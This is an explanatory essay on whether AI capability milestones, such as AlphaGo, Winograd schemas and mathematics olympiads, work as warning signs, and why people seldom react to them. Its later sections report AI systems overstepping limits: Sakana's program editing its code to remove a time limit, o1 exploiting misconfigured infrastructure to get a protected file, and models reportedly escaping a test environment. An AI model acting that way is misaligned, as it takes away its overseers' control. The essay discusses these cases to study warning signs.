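This reply made Hanson's position hard to test with any single program, since he could always count the latest success as one more tool. But he did say what would count as evidence, which was how complex strong systems with broad abilities turned out to be. Later events went against him on that measure, because the language models of the 2020s have broad abilities and come mostly from one kind of network and one basic training task, predicting text. It is still unsettled whether one system could get far ahead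 of the rest of the world, because several companies have stayed close to one another.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a third position, expecting AI to become powerful quickly but mostly without sudden leaps. In a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said Yudkowsky was still overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay credits Christiano with the further point that Go wasn't a competitive industry. Where many firms compete, one of them has usually already made the easy gains, which leaves less room for a newcomer to leap ahead.

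*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI system would succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance of a gold medal below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. The likelihood ratio is about 2, so someone who had split their confidence evenly between the two men should now give Yudkowsky's view about a two-in-three chance. A commenter had guessed that an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, but both systems won gold without solving that problem.

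### The jump in programming

Yudkowsky's proposed next sign arrived about five years after his post. In 2021 OpenAI tested models on 164 short programming problems. GPT-3 solved none of them, while Codex, a related model with extra training on public code, solved 29% on the first attempt. By early 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the average entrant in online programming contests. Both results fit his description well, since the systems fell short of expert level but were far better than earlier programs.

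AI models have since become much better at programming. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, it reported that the time horizon of public models had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on tasks that are largely about software. The growth has been fast but fairly regular, and METR now estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Yudkowsky was right about which skill to watch, but its later growth looks more like the steep, continuous progress that Christiano expected.

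His post holds up well overall. He focused on AlphaGo's learning methods rather than the game, named programming as a milestone when machines could barely program, and didn't tie his argument to one algorithm. But he didn't define "short" or say how likely a system like AlphaGo would have been if powerful AI were still fifty years away. So nobody can score the post as a forecast, and nobody in 2016 could have used it to decide how much to spend on precautions.

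### Etzioni's four canaries

Few people had listed milestones that would count as warnings when the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked for examples in 2020, in *What achievements have people claimed will be warning signs*. One person replied that a list could be made from the reasons people give for doubting current methods. If somebody argues that AI can't reach human level because it can't build good causal explanations, an AI that builds them ought to worry that person. This produces candidates quickly, but a sceptic who gives a reason for doubt hasn't promised to change their mind if that reason stops being true.

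Another reply pointed to an article that Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had published in *MIT Technology Review* that year. Etzioni accepted that people should look for early warnings, which he called canaries, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about both Go and cars. He argued that AlphaGo was not a canary, because people had done most of the work by framing the problem and designing the solution. He did count self-driving cars as one, because driving means making life-critical decisions around other people in unpredictable conditions.

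His other canaries were AI doctors, programs that could hold a real conversation, and the automatic formulation of learning problems. He used the last term to mean an AI that decides for itself what it needs to learn, sets targets, gathers and labels the data, and uses the feedback. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies AI forecasting, reprinted the article with comments in *Response to Oren Etzioni*. He agreed that an AI doing all this would be a canary and guessed it probably wouldn't happen within ten years.

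The conversation canary was the first milestone AI reached. Etzioni had told Amazon's Alexa, "My trophy doesn't fit into my carry-on because it is too large," and asked what to do, but Alexa couldn't answer. Puzzles like this, called Winograd schemas, test whether a machine can use common sense to work out what "it" refers to. Alexa was a consumer product, well behind the best research systems. In 2019, researchers at Etzioni's own institute had trained a model that solved 90% of a standard set of Winograd schemas, close to the human score of about 92%. The milestone also required substantive dialogue on a rich topic, which AI could manage by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

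It is harder to judge whether self-driving cars have reached their milestone. Etzioni wrote that this canary would die when AI achieved human-level driving. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has sold rides to the public in driverless cars since 2020. In 2025 its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same cities and found far fewer crashes that caused injuries. But Waymo chooses the areas where its cars operate, while a human driver can manage almost anywhere. Whether the milestone has been reached depends on whether "human-level" includes driving on an unfamiliar mountain road in the snow.

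AI doctors are in a similar state. In a study published in *Nature* in April 2025, Google's system AMIE used text chat to interview actors playing patients. Specialists rated it above primary-care doctors on 30 of 32 measures. That covers the interviewing Etzioni asked for, but the patients weren't real and AMIE couldn't examine them. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026) tested AI on real patients in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. But the AI was assisting the radiologists, and Etzioni had already dismissed reading medical images as a small part of a doctor's job.

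The automatic formulation of learning problems looks closer than Kokotajlo expected. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. However, people had already defined these failures and could measure them, and deciding what to work on was an essential part of Etzioni's canary.

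AI did not reach these milestones in the order Etzioni expected. He thought passing the full Turing test, in which a person can't tell a machine from a human in conversation, would prove that human-level AI had already arrived. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and a human picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A longer test with expert questioners would be much harder, but GPT-4.5 passed this version while two or three of Etzioni's early warnings were still in dispute.

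### Would there have been "ample time"?

Etzioni claimed that once AI reached one of his warning milestones, or "canaries", people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Until then, he thought, worrying about this distracted from existing problems such as unfair credit scoring.

Kokotajlo found this inconsistent. A doctor has to be good at many different things and combine them, so an AI that could replace one would already have most of what human-level AI needs. Such an AI would be a convincing canary, but the danger would be close by the time it arrived, and preparing might take many years. He compared Etzioni's advice to refusing to fund a disease-control agency until a local outbreak was already spreading. He also thought it was naive to expect preparation to consist of off-switches and red lines.

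Etzioni also argued that a small enough chance of a large enough disaster could justify almost anything. Kokotajlo answered that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon wasn't tiny. He thought it was much higher than the chance of a house fire, which people insure against.

Kokotajlo had the better argument on timing. Etzioni's case needed canaries that were close enough to human-level AI to be convincing but far enough away to leave plenty of time to prepare. He gave no reason to expect both, and he didn't estimate how long the preparations would take. AI reached his conversation milestone less than three years after he named it, which is not much time to agree on rules and build safeguards from scratch.

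### Mapping what unlocks what

Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a procedure for finding them. They thought surveys of when experts expect AI to do something were of limited use, because readers can't tell from the dates why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. Their three-step method starts from an event that people want to be warned about.

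1. Experts identify milestones on the way to the event. The organisers ask people about what they know first-hand. Machine learning researchers describe the limits of methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone, namely overcoming it.
2. A mixed group of experts links the milestones in a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The group can also mark stronger links, where B is impossible without A.
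3. The experts look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, because reaching one of those would unlock many others. They also look for bottlenecks, milestones that provide the only route to something important. Both kinds become canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate this with election manipulation. People who run online influence campaigns might report that targets stop talking once they realise they are chatting with a bot. Language ability would then be the bottleneck, and experts in language, child development and machine learning would map what it depends on. They might find that the warning sign to watch for was a program's ability to recognise emotion in text.

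The target in a second trial was AI that performs as well as an average adult at the mental skills needed for economically useful work. The milestones came from interviews with 25 experts in fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. But Cremer and Whittlestone drew the graph alone, without the group discussion in step 2 that was supposed to correct individual errors, and described it as "far from definitive".

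Cremer and Whittlestone used their graph to suggest three canaries. The first was a way of representing information that separates its parts and allows variable binding, the ability to fill the same role with different things. Someone who understands "Anna lent Ben a book" can swap the names and still know who has the book. In the graph, arrows run from this ability to grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts and flexible memory. The second canary was flexible memory itself, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge, with arrows to learning continually and to revising old interpretations when new information arrives. The third was positing unobservables, or using concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

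Whether we can tell that AI has acquired variable binding depends on what the graph's arrows mean. AI systems now write grammatical prose and win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the arrows mean that variable binding is necessary for those abilities, AI must have acquired it at some point, though nobody recorded when. If they mean only that variable binding helps, success in mathematics doesn't show that AI has it, and it may never have been a valid warning sign.

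Flexible memory has only partly developed. Language models can reuse information from earlier in a long conversation, and many can save notes and look them up later. But most don't update their networks from what they experience in use, so they aren't learning continually in the way the interviewed experts probably had in mind. The definition doesn't mention saved notes, so it's unclear whether they count.

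Researchers have tried to test whether models can reason about one unobservable concept, other people's beliefs. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such tasks, such as making a container transparent so that the character could see inside, could make an earlier model fail. Later models do better, but the milestone "uses unobservable concepts" still has no pass mark.

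A more basic problem than careless wording is Cremer and Whittlestone's assumption that AI would acquire abilities in sequence, with certain key ones unlocking the rest. Language models improved at grammar, arithmetic, reasoning about people and much else as developers trained larger networks on more text. When abilities improve together, there may be no separate moment when the underlying one appears. The method suits a target like the election example, which has a definite harm and a known obstacle, better than it suits human-level AI.

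Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged several of these risks themselves. Reaching a canary milestone might lead to very rapid progress and leave little time to respond. They preferred a low threshold for calling a milestone a canary, because watching a few harmless milestones is a smaller mistake than missing an important one. They also worried that researchers would use a good account of what AI lacks to decide what to build next. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* raises the same concern about benchmarks, since a good test makes it easier to improve a model's score.

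### What experts expected in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) contains the largest set of dated milestones from before language models. It reports a May and June 2016 survey that asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones. The 352 respondents were about a fifth of those invited, and each milestone went to a random group of at least 24 respondents. The paper presented the milestones as forecasts, not warnings, but they matter here because choosing a warning sign requires some idea of the order in which abilities will arrive.

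Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023. The experts had expected about 9. He also calculated the forecasts' Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse by at least 0.05 if all their dates had been 1.5 times later or sooner. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones, the score rose to 0.31, so the experts had some idea of which milestones would come first.

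The milestones that came later than the experts expected were in games and robotics, and those that came earlier were in language, code, speech and video. The experts had given eight milestones at least an even chance of being reached by 2023, and AI had reached four of them. The four it had missed were beating the best players at StarCraft II, beating them at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in twenty minutes, and folding laundry. AI had also reached six milestones that the experts had given less than an even chance. These were generating video from a new angle, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering two kinds of open question, and explaining a game program's moves.

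Some of these verdicts are uncertain. The milestone about explaining moves requires explanations that feel concise and complete to a layman, for any computer game that a machine can play well. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum version of the analysis, favoured counting it as reached because of the Diplomacy program Cicero and a chess game in which ChatGPT explained its moves until it began making illegal ones. But a plausible explanation may have nothing to do with why a program chose its move. Levermore's method treated the experts' forecast for this milestone as a 10% chance. If he had judged it unreached, the experts' overall score would have improved from 0.21 to about 0.185.

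Scorers have also disagreed about whether AI has reached the Atari milestone. *Atari early*, a 2020 post by the survey's organisers, counts it as reached ahead of schedule, after a DeepMind program beat the usual human benchmark on 57 games. Three years later, Levermore counted it as unreached. The survey's wording is "all Atari games", of which there are hundreds.

It was hard to prove that a milestone had been missed because the survey question was about when a task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. If no AI has beaten the best Angry Birds players, that may be because AI can't do it or because the large laboratories are working on other things. *Atari early* reports that the organisers of an Angry Birds contest cited the survey as a reason to try harder.

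The largest errors had not yet shown up when Levermore did his scoring.

| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 3 years | Not reached after 6.5 years |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 5.6 years | Not reached after 6.5 years |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 years | Reached within 6.5 years |
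| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 years | Reached after about 9.5 years |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and think of them too | 43.4 years | The proving reached after about 10 years |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The best human scored 90. AI systems have since proved theorems far beyond what a top journal requires, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The survey's final mathematics milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems, but the famous results answer questions that people had posed.

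Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was an even chance within 45 years. Respondents therefore expected AI to do research mathematics only shortly before that point, about ten years after it could write a bestselling novel. Anyone who relied on these forecasts for a warning sign would have expected AI that proves important theorems to be good at nearly everything else.

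### How much lead time did they give?

Measuring a milestone's lead time requires knowing when the danger arrived, and most of the serious risks have no such date. For misuse, a rough substitute is May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. This was one company's precaution and doesn't prove the danger was real, but it shows when a developer judged that the risk required significant action.

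AlphaGo came more than nine years before that date, Codex nearly four, and ChatGPT two and a half. The gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad came two months after it, and DeepSeek's Putnam result came later still. The mathematics milestones were the easiest to judge because they had official problems and marking schemes, but they gave no warning of this danger. AlphaGo gave the most advance notice, but in 2016 people could reasonably have seen it as just a very good Go program.

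Only the unglamorous milestones, in language and code, were both early and informative. By February 2023, anyone comparing the survey with events could see that AI was ahead of expectations at writing code and answering open questions, and behind at games and robotics. The early results weren't independent evidence, because several came from the same kind of model. But one kind of model succeeding early at several tasks was the sort of general learning that Yudkowsky had taken AlphaGo to suggest, and this time people could see it in systems that already did more than one thing. This evidence was available a little over two years before Anthropic's decision, which was enough time to build safeguards but not to debate at length whether they were necessary.

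## Why do people seldom react when a milestone is reached?

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo as a warning, but most people didn't. In an October 2017 essay, he argued that this would keep happening, whatever AI did next. He claimed that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky pointed out that a fire alarm is rather poor evidence of a fire. Most alarms are false, and smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence. Yet people who hesitate when they see smoke will leave when they hear an alarm. He explained this by common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Someone who gets up because of a wisp of smoke is relying on their own judgement in front of other people.

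Yudkowsky thought that AI results would always be more like the smoke. When a program does something impressive, anyone can reply that the task must have been easier than it looked, and sometimes they are right. He expected that people could keep giving this reply until somebody had built AGI.

He also wrote that experts said AGI was far off because they didn't know how to build it with current tools, their own work felt difficult, and the systems they used still seemed stupid. He expected all of this to stay true until very late in AGI's development. Leading-edge research is always hard for the people doing it, even though he estimated that one graduate could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

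Even the people developing a technology can be badly wrong about how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky picked these two cases, which are striking, so they don't show how often inventors make such mistakes.

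His best evidence came from a conference panel, most of whom had been agreeing that AGI was very far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could *not* do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: emptying a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles behind Etzioni's conversation canary. If people can't name a result that would surprise them, they have no milestone to react to.

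Yudkowsky suggested a test of motives for people who find the timing of AGI too uncertain to act on. They can imagine that everyone on Earth agrees there is a 50% chance of AGI arriving within some number of years, and agrees on what to do at those odds. If acting then feels easy, they were hesitating because of other people's opinions, and uncertainty about AI had little to do with it.

### What the smoke experiment found

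The argument relies on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university and left them in a waiting room with a questionnaire. White smoke then began to puff through a vent in the wall. If nobody reported the smoke within six minutes of a student first noticing it, the researchers stopped the trial. By then the smoke was thick enough to obscure the students' vision.

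Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Another ten students each sat with two actors told to ignore it, and only one of the ten reported it. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real participants, and somebody reported the smoke in only three groups (38%).

The group result is more surprising than it looks, because only one of the three people needed to report the smoke. If all three had behaved as students did alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

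Psychologists have since run many studies of the wider "bystander effect", in which people are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present. *Bystander Effect* (2019), an article for general readers, quotes a 1981 review of over 50 studies that judged the effect to have been replicated, though Latané was one of the reviewers. In *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), a later meta-analysis, Fischer, Krueger and their colleagues found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, and suggested that people recognise these faster and more clearly. They also found it was weaker when the bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors told to be passive. Judging by more recent security camera footage, large groups of bystanders in the street may be much more helpful than the laboratory work implied.

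So the smoke experiment probably overstates how passive people are when the danger is plain. But AI milestones are ambiguous, as the smoke was, and the effect seems to be strongest when the danger is ambiguous.

Researchers at Brown University came closer to testing Yudkowsky's idea by using a real fire alarm. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, 150 people did a dull picture-matching task, half in a laboratory and half in a virtual-reality copy of it. The alarm went off after ten minutes. Some participants were alone, and others stood beside an actor (or a computer-generated figure) who either ignored the alarm or walked out.

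| Situation | Left the real room | Left the virtual room |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 17 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Beside someone who ignored the alarm | 3 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Beside someone who left | 23 of 25 | 15 of 25 |

In the real room, 68% of participants left when they were alone, but only 12% left when they were with a calm companion, which is close to what Latané and Darley found with smoke and no alarm. One calm companion shouldn't have had such a large effect if alarms worked mainly by making it socially safe to leave. Some participants may have stayed because they felt obliged to finish the experiment, but those who were alone could have felt the same obligation. When the companion walked out, 92% of participants left.

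### Is it really embarrassment?

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021), who had led the 2016 survey of AI researchers, makes a similar objection. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a smoke alarm rings and people surrounded by calm actors still stay in their seats. She also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had apparently wanted to finish their meals before leaving. She thinks that when alarms do get people out, it is often for more mundane reasons. They wake people who are asleep, they make an unbearable noise, and in a university or school, someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays.

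Grace also doubts that fear of looking frightened is the main cause of inaction. In another of their experiments, Latané and Darley had people overhear what sounded like a seizure in a different room. Those who thought others could hear it too were much less likely to help, even though nobody could see what they did. FORRT's teaching resource *Bystander Effect* gives the psychologists' other explanation, that people feel less responsible when someone else might act.

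The students who ignored the smoke said afterwards that they hadn't thought it was a fire. Many thought it was steam or came from the air conditioning, and two decided it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. If they were telling the truth, permission to react wouldn't have helped, because they didn't think there was anything to react to.

Grace adds that many harmless acts are just as hard to do in company, such as wearing a cape or leaving the room because banknotes are falling past the window. She suspects that people mostly dislike standing out, whether or not they would look afraid. She also considers whether the groups might be behaving sensibly, since other people's calm is some evidence that all is well. That defence works only if the others formed their opinions independently, since the calm of three people is very little evidence if each is calm because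 of the other two.

Grace thinks concern about real dangers usually builds gradually. Someone mentions a worry half as a joke, a friend takes it seriously, and they look into it together. In the 1970s, a few biologists became uneasy about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their concern spread despite opposition from other scientists and led to the Asilomar conference on the risks, without any single result settling the matter. Grace therefore thinks people don't have to choose between acting on AI before they are convinced and waiting forever for an alarm. But she suspects that concern about AI won't build in time.

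Her most useful point is that people built fire alarms, chose how much smoke should set them off, and agreed beforehand to leave when they rang. An official who writes an evacuation rule long before any fire doesn't look scared. She recommends finding measurable benchmarks for AI and getting authorities to accept in advance what should happen when a system reaches them.

She also guessed that a famous scientist calling AI a problem would be more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because the scientist takes responsibility for the judgement. Something like this happened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post had over 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views,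 and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in two days. Several of Coxon's colleagues backed him publicly. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British minister called for an international treaty.

Coxon wasn't famous and his argument wasn't new, but Lichtenberg thinks it came at the right time, because Americans had turned against data centres earlier that year, partly over electricity prices. He adds that people find a claim more plausible the more often they see it, whether or not it is true, so the size of the reaction is no evidence that Coxon was right.

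In 2017, Yudkowsky predicted that any general panic would come by coincidence and focus on fairly trivial dangers. He looks about half right. Opposition to data centres has little to do with how capable AI is, but the danger people were discussing was human extinction, which isn't trivial. The reaction was also partly connected with AI's behaviour. In July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing development.

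### Why each step looks mundane afterwards

Social pressure can't be the whole explanation, because people who look into an alarming AI result on their own are often reassured. Scott Alexander discusses two examples in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (2024), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

The Japanese start-up Sakana built an "AI Scientist", a program that generates ideas for computer science experiments, runs them and writes papers about them. During one run it hit its time limit and edited its own code to remove the limit. The part of the program that wrote code worked by receiving an error message and a request to fix the error. In this case the error was that time had run out, so the edit was less like a machine escaping control than it sounds.

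Before releasing o1, nicknamed "Strawberry", OpenAI tested the model's hacking skills by asking it to get hold of a protected file. The testers had set up the test wrongly, so the file was out of reach. The model found another badly configured part of the system and used it to create a new test environment with the file inside. OpenAI described the behaviour as benign but noted that it had elements of power seeking. This case also has a mundane explanation, since the testers told the model to hack something and forgot to exclude their own equipment.

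Alexander concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He recalls that around 2010, people would have said that a dangerous AI would lie to its users, edit its own code to gain power or hack its way out of a test. AI systems have now done versions of all these things, and each time the details turned out to be boring.

He sees the same pattern in tests of intelligence, from Turing's conversation test through chess to poetry, and offers three explanations. Intelligence may be unexpectedly easy to imitate. People may be too vain to admit that a machine has it. Or all intelligence may consist of unintelligent steps, so that any mind would look like search or statistics to someone who understood it. He accepts all three to some extent but leans towards the last.

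If he is right about that, a mundane explanation should reassure people much less than it does. Human thought would presumably look mundane too, and people can still do a great deal of harm. A program that treats a time limit as an error to fix, as Sakana's did, might treat a safety limit the same way, even with no wish to escape.

Early false alarms can make this worse. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others correctly dismiss it because the technology is still weak, so the subject already seems silly when the technology improves. This is plausible, but people can stop dismissing such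 warnings. Coxon's made a much stronger impression than similar warnings had on at least four earlier occasions.

### Learning something, or moving the goalposts?

The most charitable explanation for this lack of reaction is that people learned the task needed less intelligence than they had thought, as Hofstadter did with chess.

Yudkowsky thinks people react far too little, but he accepts that some milestones turn out to be easier than people expected. He argues that this should happen most with the earliest successes. Nobody knows exactly how hard each task is for a machine, so the impressive tasks that machines manage first will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

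Suppose ten tasks all seem to require general intelligence, but two of them have a shortcut nobody has noticed. Machines will probably do those two first. People would then be right to say that those two were bad tests, but if they wrongly assume the same of the other eight, they will ignore the next success even though it is meaningful.

To separate this kind of learning from excuse-making, it helps to ask whether the person said beforehand what the milestone would show, and whether their reason for revising their view of the task also predicts other results. An excuse usually explains only the result that prompted it.

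Hofstadter does well on both counts. He had published his view long before Deep Blue, and he gave it up on the grounds that chess doesn't require deep thinking, which correctly implied that Deep Blue would be useless for anything but chess.

Winograd schemas are a more mixed case. Alexander recalls that several scientists had said a machine could never solve these pronoun puzzles without real understanding. When one of the GPT models did, some suggested that it had seen the known examples in its training data. That reply was reasonable at the time, because it predicted that models would fail on newly written sentences. As far as Alexander knows, nobody now claims that models can't use pronouns correctly, so anyone who still gives that reply is moving the goalposts.

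If the explanation of Sakana's program is right, a system will also leave its limits alone when nobody has asked it to fix an error. If a system removed them anyway, the original worry would return. By contrast, if someone dismisses each new result as "just pattern matching" but can't name a task that pattern matching will never do, no result could count against their reason.

The test can't be applied to people who never committed themselves, and Yudkowsky's panel suggests that this is most people. It also applies only to individuals, because the public can appear to have changed its standards when no single person has. The people who said in 2010 that a deceitful AI would alarm the world may well be alarmed now, while those who are unconcerned may never have committed themselves.

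### Would a harmful incident work better?

An incident that hurts people might seem more likely to get a response than a milestone that leaves this much room for argument. In 2026, researchers who favour an immediate halt to the development of more powerful AI examined whether such a warning shot would lead to effective action. They set eight conditions. The incident must be likely to happen, and to happen early enough. It must be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it, and it must turn them against further development. Someone must also have a workable policy ready.

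A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would easily be shocking enough to make people react, but it might be impossible to prove that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a careful attacker could spread questions across several models and accounts. Such a pandemic might not turn people against AI either, because they would want AI to help find a vaccine. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and governments have done surprisingly little since to prepare for the next pandemic.

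People respond to cyberattacks when they can feel the disruption. In 2021 criminals attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline in the United States. They reached its billing systems, not the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued for petrol. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid was technically more sophisticated and cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours, yet it made little lasting impression outside the security world. But attacks have been getting worse gradually, which gives people time to get used to them, and the obvious response to an AI-assisted attack is to buy AI-assisted defences.

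The researchers concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. They count a response as adequate only if it restrains AI development, which is a demanding standard. Better cyber defences or vaccine stockpiles would not count, though both would be sensible reactions to misuse. Their grades for each scenario are also rough judgements by people who already want a halt.

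Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion in *Will there be warning shots?*, mostly for different reasons. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from. Any disaster that serves as a warning will therefore come from a much weaker system, and people will be able to draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricks a model into helping with a bioweapon, the model's developer can say that it was too stupid to notice and that the remedy is a smarter model.

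The first part of that argument matters only for loss of control. With misuse, a small disaster could come first and give fair warning of a larger one.

They also doubt that shocks make institutions act sensibly. Before COVID-19, some biosecurity experts wanted to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. The pandemic gave governments strong reason to stop it, even if there was only a small chance that a laboratory had caused the outbreak, but as of August 2025 such research continued largely unchecked around the world. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. On this view, a shock mostly gives power to whoever has a plan ready, whether or not the plan fits the event.

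Incidents and demonstrated abilities persuade people differently because they leave different things to dispute. A milestone shows that a system can do something, but people still have to infer that the ability could lead to harm, and at that point they start arguing about whether the system used shortcuts. When an incident occurs, the harm is already evident, though people can argue about whether AI caused it and whether the remedy is less AI or more. Incidents also have victims, and often investigators and lawyers, who keep asking what went wrong after other people lose interest. However, an incident is a late warning because the harm has already begun.

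A demonstration can still prompt a reaction when the danger is easy to infer from it. The Soviet satellite Sputnik hurt nobody in 1957, but the rocket that put it into orbit could obviously also carry a bomb to America. By 1959 the budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled. It helped that scientists already wanted more funding.

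## When does superhuman skill in one domain show general ability?

It is much harder to infer what else an AI system can do from its skill at Go or mathematics than it was to infer the danger of Sputnik. What else the system can do depends on how general it is and on whether it is open-ended, meaning that it can keep producing new kinds of results instead of getting better at a fixed task. A system can have either property without the other, so they need separate tests.

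### What "general" can mean

People call a method general when they can apply it to many tasks, even if they have to train a new system for each one. AlphaZero's learning method was general in this sense, although the copy that learned chess couldn't play shogi. People also call a single system general when it can do many tasks, as a language model can. Transfer happens when training on some tasks improves a system's performance on tasks it wasn't trained on.

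Suppose a laboratory announces a system that designs computer chips better than any engineer. If the system can only design chips but was built with a general method, the laboratory can probably build specialists for other jobs, as long as it has training data and a way to score attempts. Somebody would still have to decide to train the next system and pay for it. If the system is a language model that also writes software and answers questions about chemistry, those other abilities already exist. And if practising chip design has made it better at chemistry, the announcement is a reason to expect progress in areas nobody has tested yet.

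A result in one domain is evidence about a system's other abilities only if the system does many tasks or its training transfers to other domains. Breadth is the weaker evidence, because a system may learn each of its skills separately. In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used a single network for 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It learned them mostly by imitating recordings of the same tasks. If Gato had set a record at an Atari game, that would have been little evidence about how well it could stack blocks.

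Finding out whether skill in one domain transfers to others requires an experiment. Researchers can give one of two copies of a model extra training in mathematics, then compare both on tasks that neither was trained on. Announcements of AI milestones rarely include such a comparison.

### How could anyone measure generality?

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that counting skills is the wrong approach. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. Without its weighting terms, his formula is roughly:

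intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how much of the task the system's preparation didn't cover. A system scores well if it copes with a lot of novelty after little preparation. AlphaZero needed 44 million games to master chess, while a grandmaster has played perhaps tens of thousands. AlphaZero plays better, but it gets far less skill out of each game. (The grandmaster does start with more knowledge of the world, which the formula also counts.)

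Chollet distrusts skill as a measure of general ability because developers can produce it through unlimited practice or built-in knowledge. A system developed this way could excel at any number of tasks while hardly being able to generalise. If he is right, superhuman results don't necessarily show general ability, even across many tasks.

His ARC tests are meant to put this into practice. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games and counted their actions. When the test launched, the best score among leading AI systems was 0.50%, according to the trade publication R&D World.

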